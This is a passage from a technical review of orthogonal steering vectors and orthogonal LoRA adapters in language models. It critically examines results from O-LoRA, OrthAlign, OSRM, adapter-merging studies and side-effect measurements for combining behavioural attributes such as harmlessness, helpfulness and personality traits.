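Their test of different total numbers of directions offers some support for their explanation. In the main experiments, raising the total from 8 to 20 lowered the probability given to true answers from 56.3% to 50.9% and coherence from 3.96 to 3.60, so extra capacity worsened results even without extra attributes. The results for four directions are not usable evidence because they are identical to the unsteered model's scores for BBQ, refusal and all three HelpSteer attributes, and probably do not come from a steered model.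 A direct test would use ten attributes and shrink or remove the shared subspace while keeping the private ones fixed.

### Mixed training data

Private subspaces are only as distinct as the examples used to train them. Jiang and colleagues tested this with helpfulness as the target and coherence as the contaminant. Their helpfulness set contained the most helpful answers, sampled evenly across levels of coherence so that the two attributes would not go together. They built the coherence set in the same way, trained a subspace on each, and then trained further subspaces on mixtures of the two sets. For each mixture, they measured

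$$\text{entanglement} = \frac{\|R_{\text{mix}}R_{\text{coherence}}^T\|}{\|R_{\text{mix}}R_{\text{helpfulness}}^T\|}$$

where each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value above 1 means that the new subspace overlaps more with the coherence subspace than with the helpfulness one.

When 55% of the data came from the coherence set, entanglement was below 0.62 and steering improved helpfulness by 12.5%. At about 61%, entanglement jumped to 0.83 and the improvement dropped sharply. At 80%, the improvement was only 1.5%.

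That resilience is surprising, but coherent answers are often helpful, so the contaminating examples probably taught some helpfulness too. Each mixture also trained a single $R$ without private blocks for the two attributes, so the experiment measures how robust one subspace is to mixed data, not how well MSRS separates two subspaces.

Most importantly, the experiment doesn't cover data like Ogasawara and colleagues' warmth and sycophancy items, where a single answer may show both attributes. The contamination came from adding separate examples of another attribute, and the even sampling was meant to stop the two attributes from appearing together in an answer.

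## Orthogonal updates to the model's weights

ReFT and MSRS edit a model's activations without changing its weights. Developers can also train attributes into the weights, but the attributes interfere with each other there too. For example, training a model to be helpful after training it to refuse harmful requests often makes it less cautious.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns an addition to it, called an adapter, as the product of two thin matrices:

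$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 16 has an $A$ with 16 rows and a $B$ with 16 columns, for a total of 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The adapter takes the dot product of an input $x$ with each row of $A$, multiplies the matching column of $B$ by the result, and adds these 16 scaled directions to the layer's output.

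A rank-1 adapter adds $(a \cdot x)\,b$, a steering vector $b$ whose strength depends on the current activation $x$. Overlap between the directions in $B$ therefore matters for the same reasons as overlap between steering vectors. The directions in $A$ also matter because they determine which inputs trigger the update.

### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Suppose $\Delta W_1$ makes a model cautious, $\Delta W_2$ makes it warm, and $x_1$ is an input on which the model should be cautious. Papers call the two updates orthogonal under at least three different conditions:

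| Name | Condition | Guarantee at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored inputs | $\Delta W_2 x_1 = 0$ | The warmth update doesn't change the output for $x_1$ |
| Separate outputs | $B_1^T B_2 = 0$ | The two additions are at right angles for every input |
| Zero inner product | The products of matching entries sum to 0 | The additions are at right angles only on average, over inputs spread evenly in all directions |

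A zero inner product is a weak condition, as a 2-by-2 example shows:

$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The updates $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$ are orthogonal because the products of their matching entries, 1, 0, 0 and −1, sum to zero. But their effects on an input can still add up or cancel. For the input $(1, 0)$, both updates add $(1, 0)$, so the effect doubles. For $(0, 1)$, one adds $(0, 1)$ and the other adds $(0, -1)$, so they cancel.

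Separate outputs prevent this kind of doubling and cancelling, but the warmth update can still depend on $x_1$. If the caution update adds $(1, 0)$ and the warmth update adds $(0, 1)$, the next layer receives $(1, 1)$. If that layer subtracts the second number from the first, the effect of the caution update disappears.

Protection is strongest when the warmth update has no effect on $x_1$ at any layer, because the model's whole computation for $x_1$ then stays the same. This works for tasks with different inputs, such as classifying reviews and answering biology questions, but not for attributes that should appear in the same reply. An update that has no effect on an input can't make the reply to it warmer.

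### O-LoRA: one adapter after another

The idea of orthogonal adapters comes from continual learning, where a model learns tasks in sequence and tends to forget the earlier ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, introduced O-LoRA. It trains a new adapter for each task, freezes the earlier ones and adds a penalty on overlap between their outputs. In the notation used here, the loss for task $t$ is

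$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i<t} \|B_i^T B_t\|^2$$

Earlier methods made each new update orthogonal to the gradients of previous tasks, which required storing those gradients or the old data. O-LoRA stores neither, on the assumption that the old adapters already contain the important directions.

The most useful baseline is IncLoRA, which also adds and freezes one adapter per task but has no penalty. The table gives the average accuracy of T5-large, an encoder-decoder model, after training on every task in the sequence.

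| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained on all tasks in turn | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| IncLoRA | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Training on all tasks at once | 80.0 | 76.5 |

The penalty raised accuracy by 9.4 points with four tasks and 8.4 with 15. The four-task result is cleaner because it used one penalty weight throughout, whereas Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight for some tasks in the 15-task test. In LLaMA 7B, accuracy on one four-task sequence was 76.8% with O-LoRA and 33.1% with IncLoRA. These large gains show that a model can keep its old skills, but the tasks were mostly text classification, so the results don't show that it can express several attributes in one answer.

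The penalty doesn't always help. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) compared O-LoRA with plain LoRA on ten image-classification tasks and found no significant difference in forgetting. Steele concludes that the penalty is unnecessary when tasks are already well separated. But the tasks' gradient subspaces were about 60 degrees apart with either method, so the penalty hardly changed the separation it was meant to increase. In Steele's fitted formula, forgetting also increases as tasks become more orthogonal, contrary to the assumption behind O-LoRA.

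Later papers differ on whether O-LoRA constrains inputs or outputs. Wang and colleagues write the update as $AB$, so their penalty on $A$ applies to the outputs. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) also describes a constraint on outputs. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) and *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) write the update as $BA$ and still put the penalty on $A$, so it applies to the inputs.

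Making the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ orthogonal is weaker than making the new update ignore old inputs, since $x_1$ also has parts that $A_1$ doesn't read and $A_2$ may. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) makes a related objection using the dot product of the two additions:

$$(\Delta W_1 h) \cdot (\Delta W_2 h) = h^T A_1^T B_1^T B_2 A_2 h$$

If $B_1^T B_2 = 0$, this is zero for every $h$. Making the rows of $A_1$ orthogonal to those of $A_2$ doesn't guarantee that it is zero, because $B_1^T B_2$ in the middle of the product can take any value.

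### OrthAlign: training away from an earlier preference

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, apply the idea to harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. They train for harmlessness first, with DPO and adapters of rank 16, and then protect the result:

1. Decompose the harmlessness update as $\Delta W = U\Sigma V^T$. The first 16 columns of $U$ are the output directions that the update uses. The remaining columns are orthogonal to them.
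2. Choose how many of the remaining directions to open to the next preference. To test $k$ of them, give each a singular value equal to the average of the first 16. Then measure how much more probable the preferred safe answers still are than under a reference model.
3. Keep the largest $k$ for which this measure stays within a set tolerance. By default, it must keep at least two-thirds of its original value.
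4. Collect the $k$ chosen directions in $\hat{U}$ and project the gradient for the next preference onto them, $\hat{U}\hat{U}^T \nabla L$.

In their example, the measure starts at 3.72, so the limit is 2.48. The measure falls to 2.50 with 12 extra directions and to 2.45, below the limit, with 13, so the rule would open 12.

The projection separates the updates' outputs, but the helpfulness update can still act on harmful requests. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a direction the harmlessness update never used can start to matter once the next update writes along it. The limit on $k$ is meant to contain this effect.

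Projecting the gradient may not even keep the outputs exactly separate, because common optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient individually, which can move the step out of the subspace. *Bilinear Optimization Divergence* (2026) warns that neither projecting gradients nor penalising overlap between factors guarantees that the finished update satisfies the constraint exactly. In their theory section, Lin and colleagues instead describe projecting one of the adapter's factors, which could avoid this problem if that factor is the one that produces the output.

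### What the theorems prove

Lin and colleagues prove two theorems about stability. For the first, let $g$ be a safety score that depends on the weights $\theta$. They approximate $g$ by a quadratic and protect the $k$ directions in which it curves most. If the score's gradient lies within those directions and the update $\Delta\theta$ is orthogonal to them, then

$$g(\theta + \Delta\theta) - g(\theta) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{k+1}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

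where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the largest curvature outside the protected directions.

Lin and colleagues define $g$ so that higher is safer, which means that the theorem's inequality limits how much safety can improve, when it should limit how much safety can fall. They also assume that the curvature is never negative, so safety couldn't fall under their approximation anyway. The result makes sense if $g$ is a loss, where lower is safer. Even then, the theorem protects directions taken from the curvature of $g$, while the algorithm protects the output directions of the harmlessness update, and the proof doesn't connect the two.

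The second theorem is about a single linear layer. If no update can stretch an input by more than a factor $\tau$, then after $T$ updates

$$\Big\|W + \sum_t \Delta W_t\Big\|_2 \le \|W\|_2 + T\tau$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. This is the triangle inequality, and it holds whether or not the updates are orthogonal. The theorem adds that the squared lengths of orthogonal updates sum to the squared length of their total, which is Pythagoras's theorem. It follows that orthogonal updates can't cancel one another as lists of weights. It doesn't follow that their effects on behaviour can't cancel.

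### How well OrthAlign works

Lin and colleagues trained fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B on the three preferences in turn. They used 10,000 examples per preference, taking the helpfulness and truthfulness examples from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. The harmless score is the share of responses to harmful requests that a safety classifier accepted. The helpful score is a win rate given by a judge model, and the truthful score comes from TruthfulQA. For each setting, the table shows plain DPO applied in sequence, the other baseline with the highest average score, and OrthAlign.

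| Model and data | Method | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before training | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| with UltraFeedback | DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| | RSDPO | 80.6 | 71.9 | 63.9 |
| | OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| with HelpSteer2 | DPO | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| | KnOTS | 87.1 | 59.6 | 63.7 |
| | OrthAlign | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Before training | 20.2 | 26.8 | 43.0 |
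| with UltraFeedback | DPO | 27.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 |
| | RSDPO | 71.9 | 73.2 | 63.3 |
| | OrthAlign | 78.0 | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| with HelpSteer2 | DPO | 39.2 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| | SPO | 84.0 | 65.2 | 56.3 |
| | OrthAlign | 88.1 | 67.1 | 65.3 |

RSDPO selects training pairs with a large gap in quality, KnOTS aligns separately trained adapters before merging them, and SPO adds terms for earlier preferences to the loss. OrthAlign had the best average in all four settings, by 3.0 to 5.8 points. The abstract's figure of 13.96% is much larger, apparently because it is the sum of the gains on the three scores.

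The abstract also reports improvements of 34.61% to 50.89% across the three preferences, but those figures match the gains over plain DPO in harmlessness alone. On helpfulness and truthfulness, OrthAlign was sometimes slightly better than plain DPO and sometimes slightly worse, by up to 6 points. One would expect this from a method that protects the first preference and restricts the later ones.

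The best evidence for the projection comes from Lin and colleagues, who added it to three existing methods and tested it with two preferences in Llama 3. With DPO, harmlessness rose from 71.2 to 93.8 and helpfulness from 60.2 to 65.7. Both scores also rose with the other two methods. The projection clearly helps, but it both keeps the new update away from the old one and confines the new update to a few directions.

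OrthAlign's results for different values of $k$ suggest that confining the new update to a few directions matters a great deal. Harmlessness fell from 93.8 with 12 directions to 81.3 with 26, although all of them were orthogonal to the harmlessness update. Confinement alone might even be enough, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space has on average only 0.4% of its squared length inside a 16-dimensional subspace. Projecting the new update onto 12 random directions would make it almost as orthogonal to the harmlessness update as OrthAlign's projection does, and would test whether deliberately avoiding the harmlessness update matters.

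Protection also depended on which preference was trained first. In tests with UltraFeedback, harmlessness scored 90.4 after harmlessness training alone and 88.1 after OrthAlign had added helpfulness. In the reverse order, helpfulness dropped from 77.2 to 61.9, a substantial loss on the preference that the projection was supposed to protect. Lin and colleagues still call the method robust to order because the two orders give similar average scores.

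The tests measured each attribute with different questions, as the tests of MAT-Steer did. A model could therefore score well by refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones, without having to balance caution and helpfulness in one reply.

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the conflict between safety and helpfulness comes from the training data. When they sampled answers to prompts from a safety dataset, more than 30% got the lowest helpfulness rating. Training on such prompts can teach a model that being safe means being unhelpful. Their method, MORA, rewrites the prompts so that a good answer has to be both safe and helpful, then trains the model with DPO.

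In the same four settings, MORA's average was 5.2 to 10.6 points higher than OrthAlign's. The comparison suggests that better examples can achieve more than keeping the updates apart. However, it isn't an independent replication of OrthAlign's results, because the OrthAlign scores are identical to those in the original paper and the two papers share authors.

### Merging separately trained adapters

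Training in sequence is inconvenient when different people make the adapters. Merging combines adapters after training, most simply by adding them. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found that naively merging four adapters in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming problems from 62.8% to 44.5%. When one of the four adapters was defective, the loss in mathematics roughly doubled to 21.7 points, so some apparent interference may be due to bad adapters. Merging with a scaling factor of 0.5 brought mathematics accuracy back to within the margin of error, without an orthogonality constraint.

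Merging can weaken behavioural attributes too. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that personality changes became weaker when the researchers merged updates for five traits at once. The updates had cosine similarities above 0.3.

That is high for weight updates, because unrelated updates are almost orthogonal. Two random rank-1 updates to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. *LoRI* (2025) relies on this effect to argue that interference between its adapters is negligible, and *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation* (2025) relies on it to add adapters without further adjustment. But the effect satisfies only the zero-inner-product condition. Inputs for different attributes share features such as language and prompt format, so an update that responds to one attribute's inputs will often respond to another's.

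Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, aim for ignored inputs instead. For an input $h_1$ from the first task, the merged layer computes

$$(W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)h_1 = (W + B_1A_1)h_1 + B_2A_2h_1$$

The last term is the interference, and it disappears if $A_2h_1 = 0$. The inputs usually vary in every direction, so no useful $A_2$ can map them all to zero. OSRM therefore collects activations from the other tasks and initializes the rows of $A_2$ along the directions where those activations are smallest. It then lets training change $A_2$, because freezing it hurt performance on its own task.

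In Llama 3 8B, OSRM raised the average score of eight merged language-understanding adapters from 63.3 to 72.8 when the researchers merged them by adding scaled updates. More than half of that gain came from one task, where the score rose from 10.0 to 52.9. OSRM's benefit depends on the merging method. With TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicting signs, the average fell from 53.0 to 52.7. Using more samples to estimate the directions to avoid didn't reliably help, and Zhang and Zhou suggest that avoiding other tasks' inputs too thoroughly removes useful shared knowledge.

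### Do orthogonal adapters combine better?

The best-controlled test of strict orthogonality comes from image generation. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained adapters for 30 visual concepts and merged every pair. Random masks allowed at most one adapter to contribute to each output number, so the two adapters' additions were exactly orthogonal for every input. The control used masks that dropped the same share of numbers but could overlap.

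Five people compared the images, 1,740 for each method, and chose which better showed both concepts. They preferred the orthogonal version to the control in 52.7% of cases, close to chance, so orthogonality itself made little difference. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases, probably because the masks lowered image quality.

*LILAC* (2026) also reports that ordinary merging matched or beat orthogonal adapters when combining several people or objects in one image. Using the same adapters in different layers worked better than merging them.

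The evidence from language models is weaker. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary averaging of adapters with averaging their directions and lengths separately. The two methods gave almost identical results, and the researchers conclude that the angles between adapters poorly predict how well the adapters combine. However, accuracy on the combined test was about 0.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.2% in Mistral 7B, too low to reveal much difference between methods. Also, neither method made the adapters orthogonal.

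*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the weak link between orthogonality and successful merging. It proves, for a linear approximation of a network, that tasks don't interfere if they use different internal features. Using different features also makes the weight vectors orthogonal. Orthogonality is then a result of separate features, so forcing adapters to be orthogonal may not separate tasks that share features.

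### Cost, reversibility and new attributes

Training attributes into the weights takes more preparation than steering. A CAA vector needs a few hundred contrasting pairs and no training, whereas Lin and colleagues used 10,000 examples per preference and eight large graphics processors. But once a developer has merged an adapter into the weights, it adds no computation when the model generates text.

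Steering is easier to undo than a weight update, because a developer can change a vector's strength for each request or set it to zero. With adapters, the developer can subtract $BA$ from the weights if they kept a copy, but updates trained in sequence depend on one another. OrthAlign trains for helpfulness while the harmlessness update is active, so removing the harmlessness update leaves the helpfulness update in a model it wasn't trained for.

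O-LoRA and OrthAlign can add an attribute by training one new adapter and leaving the others fixed. OSRM is less convenient because each adapter's starting point depends on activations from all the other tasks. Its existing adapters were not trained to ignore a new attribute's inputs, so a developer would have to retrain them or accept weaker protection against interference. CAA requires only one more vector, which Gram-Schmidt can make orthogonal to the existing ones without changing them.

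## Tests of whether orthogonal attributes behave independently

Most experiments score only the attributes the researchers were trying to change. To test whether orthogonal attributes behave independently, researchers need to steer one attribute, measure the others, and check whether the effects on them shrink when the overlap between the attributes' vectors is reduced. Few have removed the overlap and measured again. More often, they compare pairs of unmodified vectors with high and low overlap. This is weaker evidence, because attributes whose vectors overlap little may be largely unrelated anyway.

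### Personality traits before and after orthonormalisation

Bhandari and colleagues removed the overlap. They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B up and down on one Big Five trait at a time, using the original vectors and five modified sets. They asked the models questions from a personality inventory and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. An effect is the score when steering up minus the score when steering down, so its size can't exceed 4. The table compares the original vectors with the exactly orthogonal ones that Löwdin's method produces.

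| Model | Steered trait | Effect on that trait, original | Largest effect on another trait, original | Effect on that trait, orthogonal | Largest effect on another trait, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| | Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| | Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
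| | Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| | Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |
| Ministral 8B | Openness | 3.3 | 3.3 (agreeableness) | 3.1 | 2.8 (agreeableness) |
| | Conscientiousness | 2.2 | −2.0 (neuroticism) | 2.4 | 2.0 (agreeableness) |
| | Extraversion | 3.1 | 3.3 (agreeableness) | 3.3 | 3.0 (agreeableness) |
| | Agreeableness | 2.7 | −3.3 (neuroticism) | 2.8 | −2.3 (neuroticism) |
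| | Neuroticism | 0.7 | −1.2 (extraversion) | 0.1 | −1.1 (extraversion) |

With the original vectors, steering one trait typically moved some other trait just as much. Removing all the overlap between the vectors lowered the largest side effect by an average of 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral, although it increased for agreeableness in Llama.

Each trait has four side effects, and the largest is only one of them. The appendix gives all four for the modified vectors, and the next table averages their sizes. The cosines are for Llama.

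| Method | Largest remaining cosine | Llama, steered trait | Llama, other traits | Ministral, steered trait | Ministral, other traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half projection above a cosine of 0.5 | 0.527 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Full projection above a cosine of 0.5 | 0.466 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Löwdin | 0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Gram-Schmidt | 0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Using Löwdin's method to reduce the largest cosine between attribute directions from about 0.5 to zero hardly changed the side effects in Llama. In Ministral, it reduced the side effects and the intended effects in the same proportion.

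Gram-Schmidt did better in Llama than Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. The reversal mentioned earlier affected the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors, and the table corrects their signs. After this correction, steering conscientiousness moved that trait by 3.0, agreeableness by 0.2 and neuroticism by 0.1. With Löwdin's method, the two side effects were 2.6 and 2.0. In Ministral, Gram-Schmidt weakened the intended effects at least as much as the side effects.

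The Gram-Schmidt results also allow a stricter test. Gram-Schmidt changes at most the sign of the first vector, which here was almost certainly extraversion, because its effects match those of the original vector in reverse. The other four vectors were therefore orthogonal to the original extraversion direction. Steering agreeableness moved extraversion by only 0.7 points, but steering openness, conscientiousness or neuroticism still moved it by 2.1 to 2.3 points.

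Random variation is unlikely to explain effects of this size. Shrunken whitening produced practically the same vectors as Löwdin's method, so testing both accidentally repeated the experiment. The two sets of results differ by about 0.1 on average and by at most 0.33.

### How much the personality scores can show

Improvements are hard to detect when effects are already around 3 on a scale that allows at most 4. If the original openness vector pushes neuroticism well past the point where the judge gives its lowest rating, halving that push might not change the rating. Weaker steering would show whether orthogonal vectors separate the traits before the scores reach their limits.

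Using one judge for all the traits is a bigger problem, because GPT-4o-mini may rate an enthusiastic answer as open, extraverted, agreeable and calm all at once. Judging from the published scores, the researchers seem to have rated all five traits on answers to questions about only the steered trait, which would make this more likely. The standard 44-question Big Five Inventory has ten questions on openness, nine each on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and eight each on extraversion and neuroticism. When the researchers steered openness, all five scores were multiples of 1/10. When they steered agreeableness, the scores were multiples of 1/9, and when they steered extraversion or neuroticism, multiples of 1/8.

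The researchers therefore seem to have asked only the questions about the steered trait and had the judge infer the other four traits from those answers. If so, the measured effect of steering openness on neuroticism is based on how anxious the model sounds when it talks about art and new ideas. Its answers to questions about worry and stress might have changed much less. Asking all 44 questions every time, with a separate judge for each trait, would show whether they did.

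Bhandari and colleagues also report that the modified vectors made the text less fluent. For openness, fluency scores fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. For extraversion, shrunken whitening lowered them from 4.9 to 3.8 and from 4.3 to 3.6. They conclude that orthonormalisation removes shared components that fluent writing needs. However, the scores for the original vectors come from the team's earlier paper, so other differences between the two experiments could explain the drop. Openness also lost about as much fluency with half projection as with full orthonormalisation, even though half projection leaves much of the overlap in place. If removing shared components caused the loss, full orthonormalisation should have caused a larger one.

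The experiment is good evidence that using orthogonal vectors doesn't make personality traits look independent to a judge, but it is much weaker evidence of how strongly the traits themselves remain linked.

### Does less overlap mean smaller side effects?

Raj avoided the problem of a shared judge by testing each behaviour with its own multiple-choice questions. The rank correlation between cosine and cross-attribute effect was 0.29 when signs were kept and 0.042 when they were ignored. To test whether these correlations could be due to chance, Raj reassigned the names of the seven behaviours in all 5,040 possible orders. No other order gave a signed correlation as high as the true one, but about 60% gave an unsigned correlation at least as high.

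The signed correlation was similar in all four models, from 0.21 to 0.37, so it wasn't due to one unusual model. But a developer mainly needs to know how large a side effect will be, and the cosine doesn't show that.

The size of the side effects depended more clearly on depth and peaked 42% of the way through the model. In three of the four models, most behaviours were also easiest to steer at about that depth. The same cosine may therefore matter a great deal at one layer and hardly at all at another.

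In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured far more behaviours in free text. They chose 67, from explanation depth to the detection of harmful intent, and made steering vectors for them in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each model, about 50 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. They applied each of these vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They calculated the size of each side effect by multiplying the slope of the behaviour's score against steering strength by the range of strengths.

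Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%.

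The side effects of steering are often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among attribute pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict both effects correctly in these pairs.

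Developers sometimes check a new vector's cosine with the refusal direction to see whether the vector might weaken the model's safety training. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusal, so a small cosine is poor evidence that a vector is safe.

A more accurate way to predict side effects was to estimate what a vector turns into four or five layers later and compare that estimate with a linear probe for the other behaviour. For the side effects predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It needs only ordinary, unsteered text.

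A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects, with initiative, explanation depth and similar behaviours rising together as conciseness fell. Answer length explained at most 19% of the effects, so longer answers scoring higher on everything does not fully explain the pattern. A second judge agreed closely with the first, but people reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of the 15 behaviours they rated, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any individual effect.

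*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI agent steered with five trait vectors. All five mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential, even the vector for deference. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration shifted autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but their own traits by only 0.52 and 0.40. The vectors therefore did not control five independent traits, though they still had distinct effects on which tools the agent used. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the agent's tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

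### Attributes that are nearly orthogonal to begin with

Kang and colleagues report the most encouraging evidence for simply adding vectors. Their vectors for output language, conciseness and weaker refusals had pairwise cosines close to zero at nearly all depths. Adding the language and refusal-weakening vectors together beat written instructions in all four models on a combined score for both goals and relevance. So did adding all three.

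Language and conciseness worked less well together. The models answered briefly in the requested language, but their combined scores were on average lower than those from simply asking in the prompt. Kang and colleagues link this to a slight positive cosine between the two vectors at late layers. The cosine was higher for languages that take more tokens to write, so it may partly reflect text length.

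In Qwen 2.5 32B, adding the refusal-weakening vector reduced the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors had the highest late-layer cosine with it. With nine target languages, the two pairs would match by chance 1 time in 36. The match is less persuasive than it would be in a single planned test, because it is one example among several models and combinations. Kang and colleagues call this support preliminary.

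The location of the overlap also makes the explanation doubtful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14, but the higher cosines appear at later layers, where they added no vectors. A cosine between two vectors at the same layer doesn't measure how an edit at layer 6 interacts with an edit at layer 14.

The main score measures whether both goals succeed together, not whether one vector affects the other's attribute. A language vector that also shortened every answer could improve the score for language plus conciseness. These attributes may also combine well simply because they are unrelated.

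*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) provides stronger evidence that two attributes one would expect to be related can be separated. It compares directions that change how a model describes its attitude to risk with directions that change the risks it actually takes. The two groups were geometrically separate, and in this case they also allowed separate control. After the self-report directions were removed, vectors based on task instructions kept 97% of their effect on risk-taking, and vectors based on the model's own choices kept 92%.

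The same experiments show that pairwise checks can miss dependence between attributes. Within the self-report group, vectors for risk dispositions kept 72% of their effect on average when the researchers removed the other kinds of self-report direction one at a time, but removing them all together nearly eliminated the effect. A vector can overlap only slightly with each of several others and still lie mostly in the subspace they span. For example, a vector whose cosine with each of nine mutually orthogonal directions is 1/3 lies entirely within their span.

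### Effects that add up without being selective

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, represents one concept. The team generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained autoencoders on two small models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. By the usual measures, the features looked well separated, since most predicted only one concept.

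The researchers then steered with the feature that best matched each concept and used probes at the last layer to measure the change in every concept. If $E_{ij}$ is the effect on concept $j$ of steering with the feature for concept $i$, they define

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|E_{ii}|}{\sum_j |E_{ij}|}$$

where the sum covers only unrelated concepts. For positive sentiment, for example, it leaves out negative and neutral sentiment. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. At 0.25, the side effects together are four times as large as the intended effect. There were seven to nine unrelated concepts in each sum, so a typical side effect was about half the size of the intended one.

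Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00, so the features hardly interacted. Steering with a sentiment feature changed other concepts, but by the same amount whether or not another feature was active.

Edits can interfere in two ways. One edit can change several attributes, or the effect of one edit can depend on another. A developer can correct the first problem if the second is absent. Suppose a warmth edit of strength 1 raises warmth by 1 and sycophancy by 0.4, while a sycophancy edit of strength 1 raises sycophancy by 1 and warmth by 0.2. If the effects add, applying the warmth edit at about 1.09 and the sycophancy edit at about −0.43 raises warmth by 1 and leaves sycophancy unchanged. The calculation uses measured effects on behaviour instead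 of cosines, so it also works when the two side effects are unequal.

Side effects may not add up so neatly in larger models. The sentences in this experiment came from a simple artificial grammar, and the probes measured the last layer, not generated text. The selectivity scores come from very strong edits, which set a feature to five times its highest value in the training data. Weaker edits might be more selective.

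### Training a model around nearly orthogonal features

The experiments above either use the directions a model already has or alter steering vectors afterwards. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, instead changed the model to suit more orthogonal features. They trained a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with the loss

$$\ell = \frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|}{\|x\|} + \lambda \sum_{j<k} (f_j \cdot f_k)^2$$

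where $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The second term penalises overlap. They then inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model, so that all the information had to pass through it, and trained the model around it on mathematics problems.

The features can't all be orthogonal because there are 65,536 of them in a space of 2,304 dimensions. If they all have length 1, their root-mean-square cosine must be at least 0.0205. For random directions it is about 0.0208, so the penalty can do little except break up groups of features that overlap more than chance would predict.

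To test the result, Miller and colleagues found features for 12 first names and swapped one for another while the model solved word problems. In a problem about Mike's letters, for example, the model should write about someone else and still calculate the right number of pages. Across 3,960 swaps, the new name appeared 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. Accuracy in mathematics didn't change significantly.

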